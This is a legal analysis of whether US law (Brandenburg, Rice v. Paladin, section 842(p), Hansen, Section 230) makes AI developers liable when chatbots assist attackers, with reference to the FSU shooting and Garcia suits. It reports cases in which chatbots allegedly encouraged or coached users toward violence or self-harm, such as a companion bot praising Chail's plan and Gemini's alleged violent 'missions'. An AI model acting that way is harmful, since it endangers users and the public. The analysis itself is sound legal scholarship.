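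Incitement is a constitutional category, not a crime in itself, so a prosecutor still needs a criminal statute, such as the federal ban on soliciting violent crimes, and a victim needs a legal ground for suing. The *Brandenburg* test determines only whether the First Amendment bars the case.

### Why a chatbot's answer rarely incites

A technical answer usually does not meet the direction requirement, because explaining how a device works does not encourage the user to use it. A companion chatbot that praises a user's plan, as Jaswant Singh Chail's did before he went to Windsor Castle, comes closer to meeting it. The chatbot also addresses one identifiable person, which Hess did not. But direction includes the speaker's intent, and the developer's staff presumably did not know about Chail.

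Imminence is hard to show because attackers usually consult chatbots while still planning. Guy Bartkus researched explosives on a chat application months before he bombed the Palm Springs clinic. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a civil rights leader's speech was protected even though he had warned that people who broke a boycott would have their necks broken. The Court noted that any violence had come weeks or months later. A court might find an answer given moments before an attack close enough in time. Phoenix Ikner's last question to ChatGPT, for example, was about his shotgun's safety mechanism, but explaining how the mechanism works doesn't urge anyone to shoot.

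Whether violence was likely depends on the circumstances when the model answered. Most people who ask about past attacks never attack anyone, so a court could not infer that violence was likely just because one user later committed an attack. The evidence would be much stronger if the user had named a target, described his weapon and said he was on his way.

A chatbot could produce output that meets the test. Suppose a man tells it that he is sitting armed outside a building and losing his nerve, and it tells him to go in now. That reply advocates an imminent crime and may well succeed. According to Tone, a father makes broadly similar allegations in a pending suit, claiming that Google's Gemini coached his son through a series of violent "missions" tied to real companies and coordinates, which ended in the son's suicide. Even in such a case, the plaintiff would have to show that some person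 intended the violence. Only a developer that built its model to push users into attacks would clearly meet that requirement.

### Supplying the means

In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired him, hoping to inherit money from a settlement over Trevor's medical injuries. Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from Paladin Enterprises and followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

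Paladin wanted a court to rule that the First Amendment protected the book regardless of its publisher's intent. To get that ruling without a trial, it stipulated that it had marketed the book to criminals, had intended and known that they would use it to plan and carry out contract killings, and had assisted Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin because the book did not urge imminent violence. The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, reversed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997).

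Judge Michael Luttig reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, not detailed instructions intended to help murderers. A person who teaches a killer how to kill, intending to help him, is an accomplice even if his help consists of words. Intent to help is usually the hardest thing to prove against a publisher, but Paladin had conceded it. Luttig added that a jury could have inferred the same intent from the book's text and from the way Paladin sold it. He warned, however, that the First Amendment may bar liability where a publisher merely knows or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin settled in 1999, agreeing to stop selling the book.

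*Rice* binds only the federal courts in five states, and the Supreme Court has never decided a case quite like it. Justice John Paul Stevens came closest to addressing the issue in 2002, when the Court declined to hear *Stewart v. McCoy*, about a man who had advised street gang members on how to organize. Stevens wrote that the imminence requirement makes sense for mere advocacy but not necessarily for speech that teaches. His reasoning seems right, because instructions are just as useful a month later, while a speech to a crowd loses much of its force if the listeners go home and think about it.

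Ordinary how-to books get much more protection. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The federal appeals court in San Francisco refused to let them sue the publisher for selling a defective product or for failing to check the book's accuracy. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, although the paper and binding are, and it feared that liability would stop authors from writing about anything that might injure a reader.

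Paladin's instructions were accurate and useful to Perry, while Putnam's were dangerously wrong, yet only Paladin faced a trial. This was because Paladin admitted that it intended to help murderers, whereas Putnam's did not intend to poison anyone. A developer whose model gives an attacker accurate advice supplies the same kind of help as Paladin but, like Putnam's, does not intend harm. *Winter* may not fully protect software, however. The court compared aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, to a compass, and suggested that computer software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

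### The federal law on bomb-making instructions

Congress addressed criminal instruction directly in 1999, when it passed section 842(p) of title 18. The section makes it a crime to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information on the subject "by any means". The maximum sentence is 20 years. Publishing such information is not a crime in itself. The government must also prove one of two mental states:

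- the defendant intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence; or
- the defendant gave it to a particular person, knowing that this person intended to use it for such a crime.

The intent version can cover a website or a book because it does not require a known recipient. The knowledge version does not require ill will, so a chemist who explains a procedure to a man he knows to be planning a bombing is guilty even if he wants the man to change his mind. Neither version requires an attack or an attempt at one. In 2020 a federal court in Kansas sentenced Jarrett Smith, a soldier, to 30 months in prison for distributing such information online to an audience that included an undercover agent.

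The knowledge version may be the most natural criminal charge against a developer. Complicity usually requires purpose, but under this version a prosecutor would only have to prove that the company knew what one user planned and let the model keep explaining. Whether the company knew would again depend on whose knowledge counts as its own. The section also does not cover ordinary firearms, so it would not apply to the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge.

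Some defendants might object that knowledge is too low a standard for punishing speech. *Rice* left that objection open, but Luttig's warning concerned publishers who know that some unidentified reader might misuse their work. Knowing that the person asking is planning a bombing is much more specific. Kagan's remark in *Counterman* that intent is presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge also supports the statute.

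### Speech as part of a crime

The Constitution does not protect a robber's note to a bank teller, even though the note is speech. Courts call such communication "speech integral to criminal conduct" and usually trace the category to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), a case about picketing to force a company into an illegal agreement. The Supreme Court returned to it in *United States v. Hansen* (2023).

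Helaman Hansen cheated hundreds of noncitizens by promising them American citizenship through "adult adoption", a path that did not exist. The government charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to live in the country illegally. He argued that the law was broad enough to punish a grandmother for writing to tell her grandson to stay. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for seven justices, read "encourages or induces" more narrowly, to mean criminal solicitation and facilitation, which both require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act. She wrote that speech with that intent "has no social value" and therefore has no constitutional protection.

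*Hansen* did not require the unlawful act to be imminent. It strengthens the reasoning in *Rice*, because facilitation is another word for aiding and abetting. Under *Hansen*, when a complicity charge requires intent, proving that intent probably also defeats the First Amendment defense. The First Amendment helps a developer most when the charge or lawsuit rests on recklessness, negligence or a defective design.

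Speech integral to criminal conduct must serve a separate crime, as a robber's note serves the robbery. Otherwise, a legislature could outlaw some kind of speech and then declare it integral to that new crime. Florida's proposed offense for companies whose AI systems participate in crimes would meet this condition if it required an intent to help. If it required only recklessness, or no mental state, developers could argue that the state was punishing answers that *Hansen* does not cover.

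### The four cases

In the *unknown user* case, a developer has a strong constitutional defense to any claim that its model's answer was incitement or criminal instruction. Nobody at the company urged the attack, intended it or knew of it, so a charge under either version of section 842(p) would also fail.

The *flagged user* case depends on what reviewers learned before the model answered. The knowledge version of section 842(p) would fit if they read that a man wanted to bomb a building and let the model explain how, but not if they had banned him and failed to recognize him when he returned.

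In the *known organization* case, the developer cannot rely on *Brandenburg*, because *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* allows Congress to ban even peaceful training for designated groups.

There are two kinds of *purpose-built model*. If a developer tunes a model to plan attacks and sells it to would-be attackers, the model is the closest equivalent of *Hit Man*, and the developer's advertising would serve the same purpose as Paladin's stipulation. A model tuned to write racist manifestos or praise past killers is closer to Brandenburg's rally. If a model's output counts as speech, the Constitution probably protects most of what the second kind produces, even if its developer hopes readers will turn violent one day.

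### Whose speech a model produces

Speech normally has a speaker, but a chatbot's answer may not have one. The user only asked the question, and the developer's staff trained the model without choosing the words of the answer. A court may have to decide whether the First Amendment applies to chatbot output at all before it decides how much protection that output deserves.

Developers can claim a model's output as their own expression. They select training data, reward some answers over others and write instructions about tone and subject, much as an editor shapes a magazine without writing the articles. The Supreme Court gave video games full protection in 2011, although players decide much of what happens on the screen. But a company that calls an answer its own speech will find it harder to deny that it supplied whatever help the answer contained.

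Users have an interest too, because the First Amendment protects people who receive information as well as those who send it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who would read the mail, without asking whether the foreign senders had any. On that reasoning, an American could have a right to read a chatbot's answers even if the software and its developer had no right to produce them.

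Some users also rely on chatbots to write. Eugene Volokh, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), discussed a stalking victim's request for a court order making OpenAI cut off the man accused of threatening her. He saw no constitutional problem with OpenAI choosing to end the man's access, but objected that the victim's lawyers had not considered whether a court order would unconstitutionally restrict the man's ability to create speech with ChatGPT. Developers can therefore ban dangerous users more freely than governments can order them to.

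Finally, a model's output might not be anyone's speech. The TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that language models produce text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. The clinic compared this output to works that copyright law does not protect because no human created them. If so, a legislature could regulate a chatbot's answers much as it regulates the safety of products such as cars.

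On that view, chatbot output would fall outside the First Amendment altogether, and a state could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that governments could use such power to rewrite the past and distort people's understanding of the present. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) also concludes that many outputs are protected speech. The readers' rights approach avoids the danger without pretending that a model has opinions, and it seems the soundest of the three. It would give an attacker little protection, because the right to receive information doesn't cover help that an accomplice has no right to give.

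*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), by Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, was an early attempt to apply these rules. It uses the phrase "AI-generated speech" because the term fits existing doctrine, but notes that AI systems are not persons. It describes them as possible conduits for speech in the training data, for the developer's choices in training, and for chance. How much each contributes depends on the system's design. A model that composes freely, unlike a system that only quotes its sources, can produce harmful text that it never encountered in training.

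The article examines defamation, wrongful death and speech integral to criminal conduct, and finds many obstacles to holding anyone liable. It still opposes blanket immunity for AI companies, along with broad liability. It argues that judges should consider how each system works and what their rulings would encourage engineers to build.

### *Garcia* and later cases

The first major ruling on whether AI output is speech came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and a defective product.

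Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. It cited suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News. Judges had rejected those suits because they feared that liability would make artists avoid dark subjects altogether.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. But she wrote that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it leaves its decisions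 to an AI tool.

The ruling was a refusal tied to the early stage of the case, as *The Listener's First Amendment* describes it. Conway could have reached a different conclusion after hearing evidence about how the company designed its characters. Some accounts made the ruling sound more decisive than it was. The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), for example, suggests a final answer.

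The company's supporters wanted an immediate appeal, but a defendant in federal court usually needs permission to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) backed the appeal, as did the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from the digital rights groups CDT and EFF. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled. Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, although plaintiffs can still cite it.

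Defamation cases have tested AI companies' liability for false statements about people. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. In July 2026 Google lost its bid to dismiss a similar suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). These cases are in tension with the view that AI output is nobody's speech, because a libel claim requires someone to have published a statement.

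Courts have begun to deal with two of the three areas that Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley examined, defamation and wrongful death. The third is speech integral to criminal conduct, and no American court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answer to an attacker falls into that category.

### The Florida State University suit

Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint says ChatGPT should have had safeguards to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

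The First Amendment became part of the dispute in the autumn. After OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, Joshi argued that the company could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. In a later motion covering three suits over the shooting, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Its other defenses include the argument that ChatGPT isn't a product. No court appears to have ruled on the constitutional question by early December 2026.

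OpenAI's position is strongest if the judge considers each answer separately. A fact about when a building is busy or how a gun works could appear in a reference book, and under *Winter* the publisher of that book would owe its readers no duty. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on this basis. It argues that "advised" is the wrong word because ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill.

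Joshi has a stronger case if the judge considers the conversation as a whole, because answers that are harmless on their own may amount to planning help when one person receives them in order. John Banzhaf, a law professor quoted in The College Fix's *Accusations grow over ChatGPT's possible role in Florida State U. shooting*, expects First Amendment defenses to fail and points to the suit over a book that a murderer used for advice. If he means *Rice*, the comparison omits Paladin's concession that it meant to help killers, which decided that case. OpenAI has made no similar concession.

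Joshi's best answer to the First Amendment defense may be that OpenAI failed to alert anyone. When a California family blamed Netflix's algorithm for recommending a drama about suicide to a vulnerable girl, the court dismissed the case, reasoning that "Without the content, there would be no claim" (quoted in Tone). A claim that ChatGPT gave Ikner bad answers fails the same test. But a claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone depends on what Ikner typed, so it could succeed even if ChatGPT had refused every request. Negligence law determines whether OpenAI had a duty to alert anyone.

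The judge could also avoid the constitutional question, since American courts prefer to decide cases on other grounds where they can. A ruling that OpenAI owed the victims no duty would end the negligence claim without settling whether output is speech. Miller (2026) points out in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting could give a court another chance to decide the question. But a judge there could avoid it in the same way.

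### One passage in three settings

Suppose the same technical passage appears in a library book, in a search result and in a chatbot's answer to a user who has said he wants to kill people.

| | Library book | Search result | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who composed the passage | The author | The author of a web page | The model, in response to the user |
| Who receives it | Any borrower | Anyone who types a similar query | One user |
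| What the supplier's records show about his aim | Usually nothing | Perhaps a revealing query | The aim, in his own words |
| What the supplier's staff know about his aim | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

The information is equally useful to the user whether it comes from a library, a search engine or an AI model. Providing it isn't incitement in any of these cases, because the passage doesn't urge anything. Ordinarily, it also isn't criminal instruction of the kind that *Rice* or section 842(p) would punish, because nobody at the library, the search company or the developer intends or knows of a crime.

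The setting matters much less when the person providing information knows that the recipient plans a crime. If a borrower tells a librarian that he is planning a bombing and she finds him a passage on explosives, she may have violated section 842(p), even though anyone else could borrow the same book. A developer's employee who reads that a user has the same plan and lets the chatbot send him the passage is in the same position. The user's messages show what a human adviser would have known, but under present law the prosecutor must still prove that a human actually knew it.

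Libraries and chatbots differ more in how many innocent people a rule would affect. Making libraries liable for the passage would push them to remove the book, and students and historians would lose access to it. A rule that applied only when a user had stated a violent aim would, in principle, require a chatbot to refuse only that user. This narrower effect makes the rule easier to defend under the First Amendment.

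Tone doubts that developers could follow a rule so precisely. They can't review every answer, so they might block whole subjects instead. This objection weakens as models get better at distinguishing novelists from people planning to kill, but the risk of lawsuits would still push companies to refuse doubtful requests.

Assuming that the passage is identical also favors the developer. In a real conversation, the model might correct the user's mistakes or adapt the passage to his target, producing text that no library would have in quite the same form. Tone generally opposes liability for chatbot output but accepts that courts distinguish a stranger's general explanation of a crime from informed coaching through a specific crime. OpenAI's argument that its answers were already public applies to the passage, but it doesn't extend to such coaching.

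Search results are becoming harder to classify because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links. A link leads to someone else's words, while the company's own model composes the summary, even when both give the user the same information.

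## Section 230 and generated text

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post, so the outcome of a lawsuit can depend on whether a passage came from someone else's web page or from the company's own model. Courts have relied on the law to reject many suits by terrorism victims against social media companies. If it also covers chatbot output, it would bar most claims based on a model's answers to an attacker, however dangerous those answers were.

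Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. A user of a Prodigy message board had accused a brokerage firm of fraud, and a New York judge held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it screened its boards for offensive posts. Under that ruling, a service that screened nothing would have been safer, and Congress wanted services to be able to moderate without becoming responsible for everything they missed. AI developers that monitor conversations face much the same problem, but Section 230 solves it for them only if it applies to generated text.

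### The three elements

A defendant is immune under Section 230 if three things are true:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website or an app.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. The information came from "another information content provider".

A hosted chatbot easily meets the first element, being an interactive computer service, because the definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server. The main obstacle is the third element, that the information come from another information content provider. The statute, as reprinted in the Wyoming Legislature's *47 USCS § 230*, defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online, so one piece of text can have two providers. A website that helps a user write a libelous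 post can't claim that the post came only from the user.

Where Section 230 applies, it protects a company even if the company ignored a warning, because none of the elements of immunity concerns what the defendant knew. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran told AOL that the advertisements were fake, but the federal appeals court in Richmond still held AOL immune.

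Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the second element by suing over something other than publication. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a networking site for models because it had not warned her about two men who used the site to find victims. The Ninth Circuit let her suit proceed because the company could have warned her without changing or removing any post. A claim that OpenAI should have called the police is similar and might survive even if Section 230 covers everything ChatGPT writes.

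### How much help is too much

Every website that hosts users' posts shapes them a little, if only by choosing the categories they appear in. *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008, is the leading case on how much a site can shape posts before it loses its Section 230 immunity.

Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. To register, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site used their answers to decide which listings to show them. Housing groups sued for discrimination. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that a site helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Roommates.com had written the questions, required answers and built its search system around them, so it was not immune for that part of the service. It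 was immune for what users wrote in a free-text box about the roommate they wanted, even though some of their comments were openly discriminatory.

Kozinski gave an example that applies well to AI. An editor who deletes "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art has created a libel, whereas correcting the spelling of a message that was already libelous doesn't contribute to the libel.

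A defendant without Section 230 immunity can still win the case. Roommates.com lost its immunity in the Ninth Circuit but won there in 2012, when the court decided that fair housing law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.

### Recommendations

The terrorism cases tested whether a platform loses its immunity by recommending a post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families sued under the Anti-Terrorism Act, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had suggested Hamas material and users sympathetic to the group to people likely to be interested. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims because arranging other people's content is part of publishing it. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part because he thought Facebook sends a message of its own when it suggests a friend.

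*Gonzalez v. Google* brought the question to the Supreme Court after the Islamic State killed an American student in Paris in 2015. The Court declined to answer it because *Taamneh* had already disposed of the claims. At oral argument, however, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that artificial intelligence writes poetry and polemics, said this went beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and assumed that Section 230 would not protect it. He was testing a lawyer's argument, and his remark has no legal force, but it is the closest any justice has come to addressing chatbots under the statute.

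The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, went further than Katzmann in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl, had died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. The Supreme Court had just said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that platforms engage in expression when they curate their feeds. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

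Other appeals courts have not followed it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the gunman. The appeals court in Richmond dismissed her claims under Section 230, treating the algorithm as a way of publishing other people's posts. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) takes the same position.

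*Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that New York's highest court voted four to three in November 2026 to uphold the dismissal of claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit over the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The court found that the shooting was not a foreseeable consequence of how the companies had designed their platforms. An AI developer could make the same argument whether or not Section 230 applies.

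Users made the videos and posts in all these cases. A judge who agrees with *Force* can therefore still hold that Section 230 immunity doesn't cover a chatbot's answer, and a judge who agrees with *Anderson* would almost have to reach that conclusion.

### Composing, summarizing and repeating

Section 230 probably treats generated text differently depending on how the model produces it. If a user asks how to get past the guards at a particular building and the model writes an original plan, the developer's system contributed the part that makes the answer harmful under the *Roommates.com* test, so the immunity probably doesn't apply.

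If the model instead displays a paragraph from a web page, with a link, it works much like a search engine, and the developer has a good claim to immunity for that paragraph. Immunity is harder to claim for a summary. The developer could point to the definition of "access software provider" (reprinted in OpenCasebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials), which includes software that can "digest", "reorganize" or "translate" content. But the definition describes which companies can claim the immunity, and those companies must still show that the content came from someone else.

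Kozinski's example of the deleted "not" suggests a sensible rule for summaries. If a summary faithfully repeats a page's instructions for making a weapon, the dangerous part came from the page, but the model contributed it if the page describes a failed attempt and the summary supplies the missing step.

Section 230 immunity is strongest when a model repeats what the user supplied. A man who pastes in his own attack plan and asks for a Spanish translation gets back his own ideas. If he asks the model to find and fix the plan's weaknesses, the corrections come from the model. A long conversation may contain both kinds of text, and a court would have to decide which passages the plaintiffs' claims are based on.

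A company that builds someone else's model into its product may have a better claim to Section 230 immunity than the model's developer. A bank, for example, could argue that its chatbot's answers came from "another" provider, the company that trained the model. The argument is weaker if the bank wrote instructions that led to the harmful answer. No court appears to have settled the question.

### The case for immunity

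Developers' best argument is that a model creates nothing by itself, because it learned from text that other people wrote and answers only when a user tells it what to write. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, make the second part of this argument, noting that generated content depends on the user's input and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Courts have protected such neutral tools even when criminals used them.

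The argument can be taken further in a case involving an attack. A building's opening hours are harmless information unless someone plans to shoot the people inside. If the user's plan makes the answer dangerous, the user arguably contributed the illegality, since the model supplied only a fact.

The argument against immunity begins with Section 230's definition of an information content provider, which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content. When a user asks for a plan, the model writes it. The training data had many authors, but none of them wrote this answer, and a human writer who learned from library books is still responsible for what he writes. Neutrality is also a weak defense, because a tool that treats every user alike may still write the harmful sentence, whereas a recommendation system only chooses who will see it.

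The reply seems right for detailed plans and corrections, but less clearly right for isolated facts. OpenAI says it gave the Florida State University gunman only facts. But Section 230 doesn't protect a statement just because it is factual, and a company that composes a factual sentence has still created it. OpenAI's objection fits better under the First Amendment or the rules on fault and causation.

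### *Bouck v. Meta*

The best evidence of how courts treat generated text comes from two rulings about investment scams. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of a scheme to inflate Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that uses generative AI to produce new versions of an advertiser's message. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the advertisements without the scammers' ideas, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta", according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

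On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a nearly identical suit whose plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements. The scammers alone had written the advertisements, and he called amplification "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* reports. The two cases had the same judge, defendant and type of fraud, and the result depended on whether Meta's software had allegedly helped write the text.

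A chatbot's answer seems less likely to qualify for Section 230 immunity than the advertisements in *Bouck*, because the scammers there supplied a message for Meta's tool to improve, whereas an attacker who asks an open question may supply no part of the answer. According to the excerpts on The Volokh Conspiracy, Seeborg also relied on an earlier case in his district, *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which a businessman sued over fake advertisements that used his identity to sell cryptocurrency investments.

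*Bouck* is only a trial court's ruling on the pleadings. The law firm Finnegan describes it as guidance on what plaintiffs must allege to survive a motion to dismiss. Seeborg dismissed the case in June 2026, before the plaintiffs could prove their allegations. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false advertisements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such class actions under state law. The plaintiffs had overcome one defense, Section 230, only to lose to another. Victims of an attack could similarly get past Section 230 by proving that a developer wrote the answers, but still lose because they can't prove fault.

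Seeborg's March ruling also addressed whether a company knows what its software detects. Meta had argued that automated tools, not people, reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg replied that Meta chose to use those tools and could not plead ignorance on the ground that software did the first check. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog criticizes him for deciding, without much analysis, when a machine "knows" something. His remark concerned civil claims for aiding fraud, but a plaintiff would quote it in a case where software raised a safety flag that no employee read.

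### What OpenAI has argued

In November 2025, OpenAI argued that Section 230 blocked claims by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before killing himself, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had taken a different view at a Senate hearing in 2023. Semafor quotes him as saying, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework."

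In the shooting cases, no published account shows OpenAI using Section 230 as a defense. Vandana Joshi's lawyers expected it to do so in her suit over the Florida State University shooting and argued against the defense in her complaint, according to News4Jax's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). But according to Law360, OpenAI argued in its motion that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) also reports an argument about the duty to warn and none about Section 230. News reports summarize long filings, so OpenAI may have raised the defense without any reporter mentioning it.

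OpenAI would have good reasons not to emphasize Section 230. Claims that it should have called the police may not treat it as a publisher, and a clear ruling that the statute doesn't cover ChatGPT would help plaintiffs in every later case. OpenAI has also asked the American court to send the Tumbler Ridge suits to British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Canada has no equivalent statute, so OpenAI probably doesn't expect to win the cases on Section 230.

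The defense has also become less useful in San Francisco, where the Tumbler Ridge suits are pending. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 suits over social media addiction proceed without deciding how Section 230 applied to them, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court held that the section is a defense against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case may therefore have to go through a trial before it can appeal. Masnick (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* that the law's main benefit was ending bad cases early.

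### Federal crimes, state crimes and terrorism suits

Section 230 has no effect on the enforcement of federal criminal law. A developer facing federal charges of providing material support or violating the law on bomb-making instructions could not use Section 230 as a defense.

The plaintiffs in *Force v. Facebook* invoked Section 230's exception for enforcement of federal criminal law. They argued that a civil suit based on material support helps enforce a criminal statute, because material support is a federal crime. The Second Circuit disagreed, because a private suit for damages is not a criminal prosecution. Civil suits under the Anti-Terrorism Act therefore remain subject to Section 230, even when the same facts would support an indictment.

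Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law but not for state criminal law. It bars liability under any state law that is inconsistent with it, and in 2016 a California judge relied on it to dismiss state pimping charges against Backpage's executives. Congress later created an exception for some sex trafficking and prostitution cases, but not for murder. If Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI leads to charges, the company could therefore raise a Section 230 defense that would not be available in a federal prosecution. Florida would reply that the defense doesn't apply because ChatGPT wrote its own answers.

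Section 230 immunity depends on who wrote the content, so the four standard cases turn out differently than under laws that depend on what the developer knew. In the *unknown user* and *flagged user* cases, the immunity probably does not cover operational help that the model composed, whatever reviewers had read. The developer of the *purpose-built model* has an even weaker claim to immunity, since it trained the model to produce the harmful material. In the *known organization* case, a developer has its best claim to immunity from a victim's suit if it only translates the group's letters, because the group wrote them. The immunity would still not protect the developer from prosecution under section 2339B.

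### Bills in Congress

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House, have both said that it doesn't cover generative AI. But judges give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades later, and some members of Congress want to change the text. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed immunity for claims involving the use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

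The bill was worded so broadly that a platform hosting a fake video might have lost its immunity because a user had made the video with AI, even if the platform supplied no AI tool. A narrower bill would cover only text that the defendant's own model composed, which is roughly what *Bouck* already does.

Other proposals don't single out AI. A draft from Senator Warner's office, *Section 230 as a redline*, would deny protection to a provider that created the speech "in whole or in part" or funded its creation, and would make the provider prove that it qualifies. Jimmy Patronis, a Florida congressman, wants to repeal the section and cited the Florida State University shooting as a reason, according to Gadget Review's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT Helped Plan FSU Shooting*. That case is a weak argument for repeal if Section 230 already doesn't protect ChatGPT's answers, as seems likely.

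No bill excluding generative AI from Section 230 appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Repealing Section 230 would leave constitutional defenses in place. In *Section 230*, an overview written for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) expect the First Amendment to block some claims over hosting other people's speech, but probably fewer than the statute does.

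### Whose words the developer claims

Social media companies can invoke both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta relied on both in August 2026, when it asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling about addictive design, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). In the Buffalo litigation, a lower New York appeals court described the companies' position in 2025 as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". Under that position, Section 230 protects recommendations if they are a way of publishing users' posts, and the First Amendment protects them if they are the platform's own speech.

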